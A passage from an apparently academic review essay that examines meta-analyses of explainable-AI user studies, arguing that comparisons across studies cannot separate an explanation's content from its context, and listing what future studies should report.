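However, Müller had to infer from each article what kind of thinking the task required, and acknowledges that such judgments are prone to error. Müller's account, like the cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, would be more convincing if researchers first rated how well the map matched the task and then used those ratings to predict the results of new studies.

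The review provides much less evidence about users. At least 42 of the 68 studies used lay people, and only one examined the effect of expertise in the subject. In that study, more experienced radiologists benefited from finer detail in the maps, while less experienced ones benefited from a conventional color scheme. The review also excludes simulated explanations, such as those in Müller's own railway experiments, so that the findings would apply to real AI. Müller notes that this may have excluded some of the better-designed studies.

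### What explanation types leave out

Haag also compared three types of explanation, using the studies in which the control group got the AI's advice alone.

| Explanation type | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between explanation types were not significant (p = 0.49), and Haag concludes that type doesn't systematically affect performance. The intervals are too wide for such a firm conclusion. They are consistent with counterfactuals doing noticeable harm or helping more than attributions appear to. For the same reason, the significant result for attributions doesn't show that they are better than the other types.

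The three types also don't correspond to three kinds of content. Haag's comparison with no help includes Chen, Johnson and colleagues' experiment, in which LIME helped people and SHAP didn't. Haag counts both methods as feature attribution, although they answer different questions. Haag's counterfactual group includes *anchors*, conditions under which the AI's output stays the same, which is nearly the opposite of what a counterfactual conveys. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* lists still more methods under "local feature importance," from the weights in a simple formula to the attention patterns of a neural network.

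Even with precise categories, an average over different tasks could hide the effect of content. In this invented example, each number is an explanation's effect in standard deviations:

| | Decide whether to accept a flag | Tell an applicant what to change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Counterfactual | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Choosing the better content makes a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in either task, but the averages are identical. Haag similarly calls explanation type a coarse determinant of how well an explanation fits a task. Haag's result is compatible with this example, but the example doesn't show that real explanations behave this way.

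To make the studies comparable, Haag left out those in which people predicted the AI's output and those in which they didn't see the explanation during the task. This excluded many experiments on what people learn from explanations. The lack of a difference between explanation types therefore applies, at most, to people making right-or-wrong decisions while they can see the explanation.

### Why comparisons between studies can't isolate a cause

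Müller shows that counting how many studies find an effect of each factor is a misleading way to identify the important ones, because the count partly reflects what researchers chose to vary. The explanation method made a difference in 36 of the 68 saliency-map studies, more than any other factor, but 54 studies had varied the method and very few had used more than one task. When Müller compared results across studies instead, the task seemed to matter a great deal and the method surprisingly little.

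Comparisons across studies are hard to interpret because nobody randomly assigned participants to one study or another. If explanations help more in hospital studies than in loan studies, that could be because the hospital studies also used experts, heatmaps or a more accurate AI. Researchers also measure success in different ways. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that Rong and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results of user studies mainly to differences in evaluation methods.

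More studies don't solve this problem. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyze 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People's gains from working with an AI, compared with working alone, were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Gains were also larger where the AI was better at the task than people were. If the AIs that gave explanations were also more capable, their better advice, rather than the explanations, could account for the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each study feature separately and caution that such tests can't isolate any one feature's contribution.

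Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they got both, it did better by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, but the interval for this estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

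Feedback could plausibly matter this much, because it lets people learn when an explanation accompanies bad advice. Feedback is part of the context, so the value of the same explanation content would then depend on context. But only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations alone, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Berger and colleagues added 12 other study features to the analysis, one at a time, to check whether any could account for the pattern, and its direction stayed the same. This makes the finding more credible, but a feature that nobody recorded could still explain it. Giving feedback to a random half of the participants would test the idea directly, and this is easy to do in an artificial task.

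### What studies would have to report

A future meta-analysis could separate content from context only if the original studies described both in much more detail.

| What to report | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| What the explanation told people, separately from its format and the method that produced it | Grouping studies by content |
| Whether the explanation was correct | Separating useless content from false content |
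| The possible decisions and their payoffs, and everything else participants saw | Calculating how much the explanation could have helped |
| The AI's accuracy on the test cases, with separate results for right and wrong advice | Separating better judgment from greater agreement with the AI |
| Participants' knowledge, training, feedback, time and stakes | Comparing contexts |
| Every participant's answer to every case | Recalculating results in a common way and following learning over time |

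Some reviewers have started to record what information explanations give users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) classifies this separately from how the system generates the explanation, the explanation's format and whether users can interact with it. But reviewers can only record what the original articles report. Haag couldn't analyze the effects of AI accuracy or explanation validity because most studies either didn't report them or varied too little. Haag also had to exclude eight articles because the variation in participants' scores was unavailable.

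A meta-analysis that averages only the gains ignores how much room for improvement each task left, so the details of the decision matter. Guo and colleagues estimate this room at roughly 10% for detecting fake hotel reviews and 15% for judging sentiment, if explanations helped people use all the information in the texts.

Besides reporting their studies better, researchers need to test the same explanations in more than one context. If every study of heatmaps took place in a hospital and every study of counterfactuals in a bank, even well-reported results couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the setting. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) does part of this by testing explanations of XAI charts in several scenarios within one experiment. The benefit of the explanations didn't differ significantly between scenarios for either perceived understanding (p = 0.43) or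 perceived trust (p = 0.50). But these were participants' own ratings, which often don't match how well people perform.

To compare how counterfactuals and attributions affect performance, each study could randomly assign its participants to one or the other. A meta-analysis would then combine the differences found within each study, rather than comparing counterfactuals from one study with attributions from another. A similar difference for loans, X-rays and invented creatures would be evidence that content has a general effect. If the difference varied, researchers could look for possible reasons in the reported details of each context and test them by changing one detail at a time.
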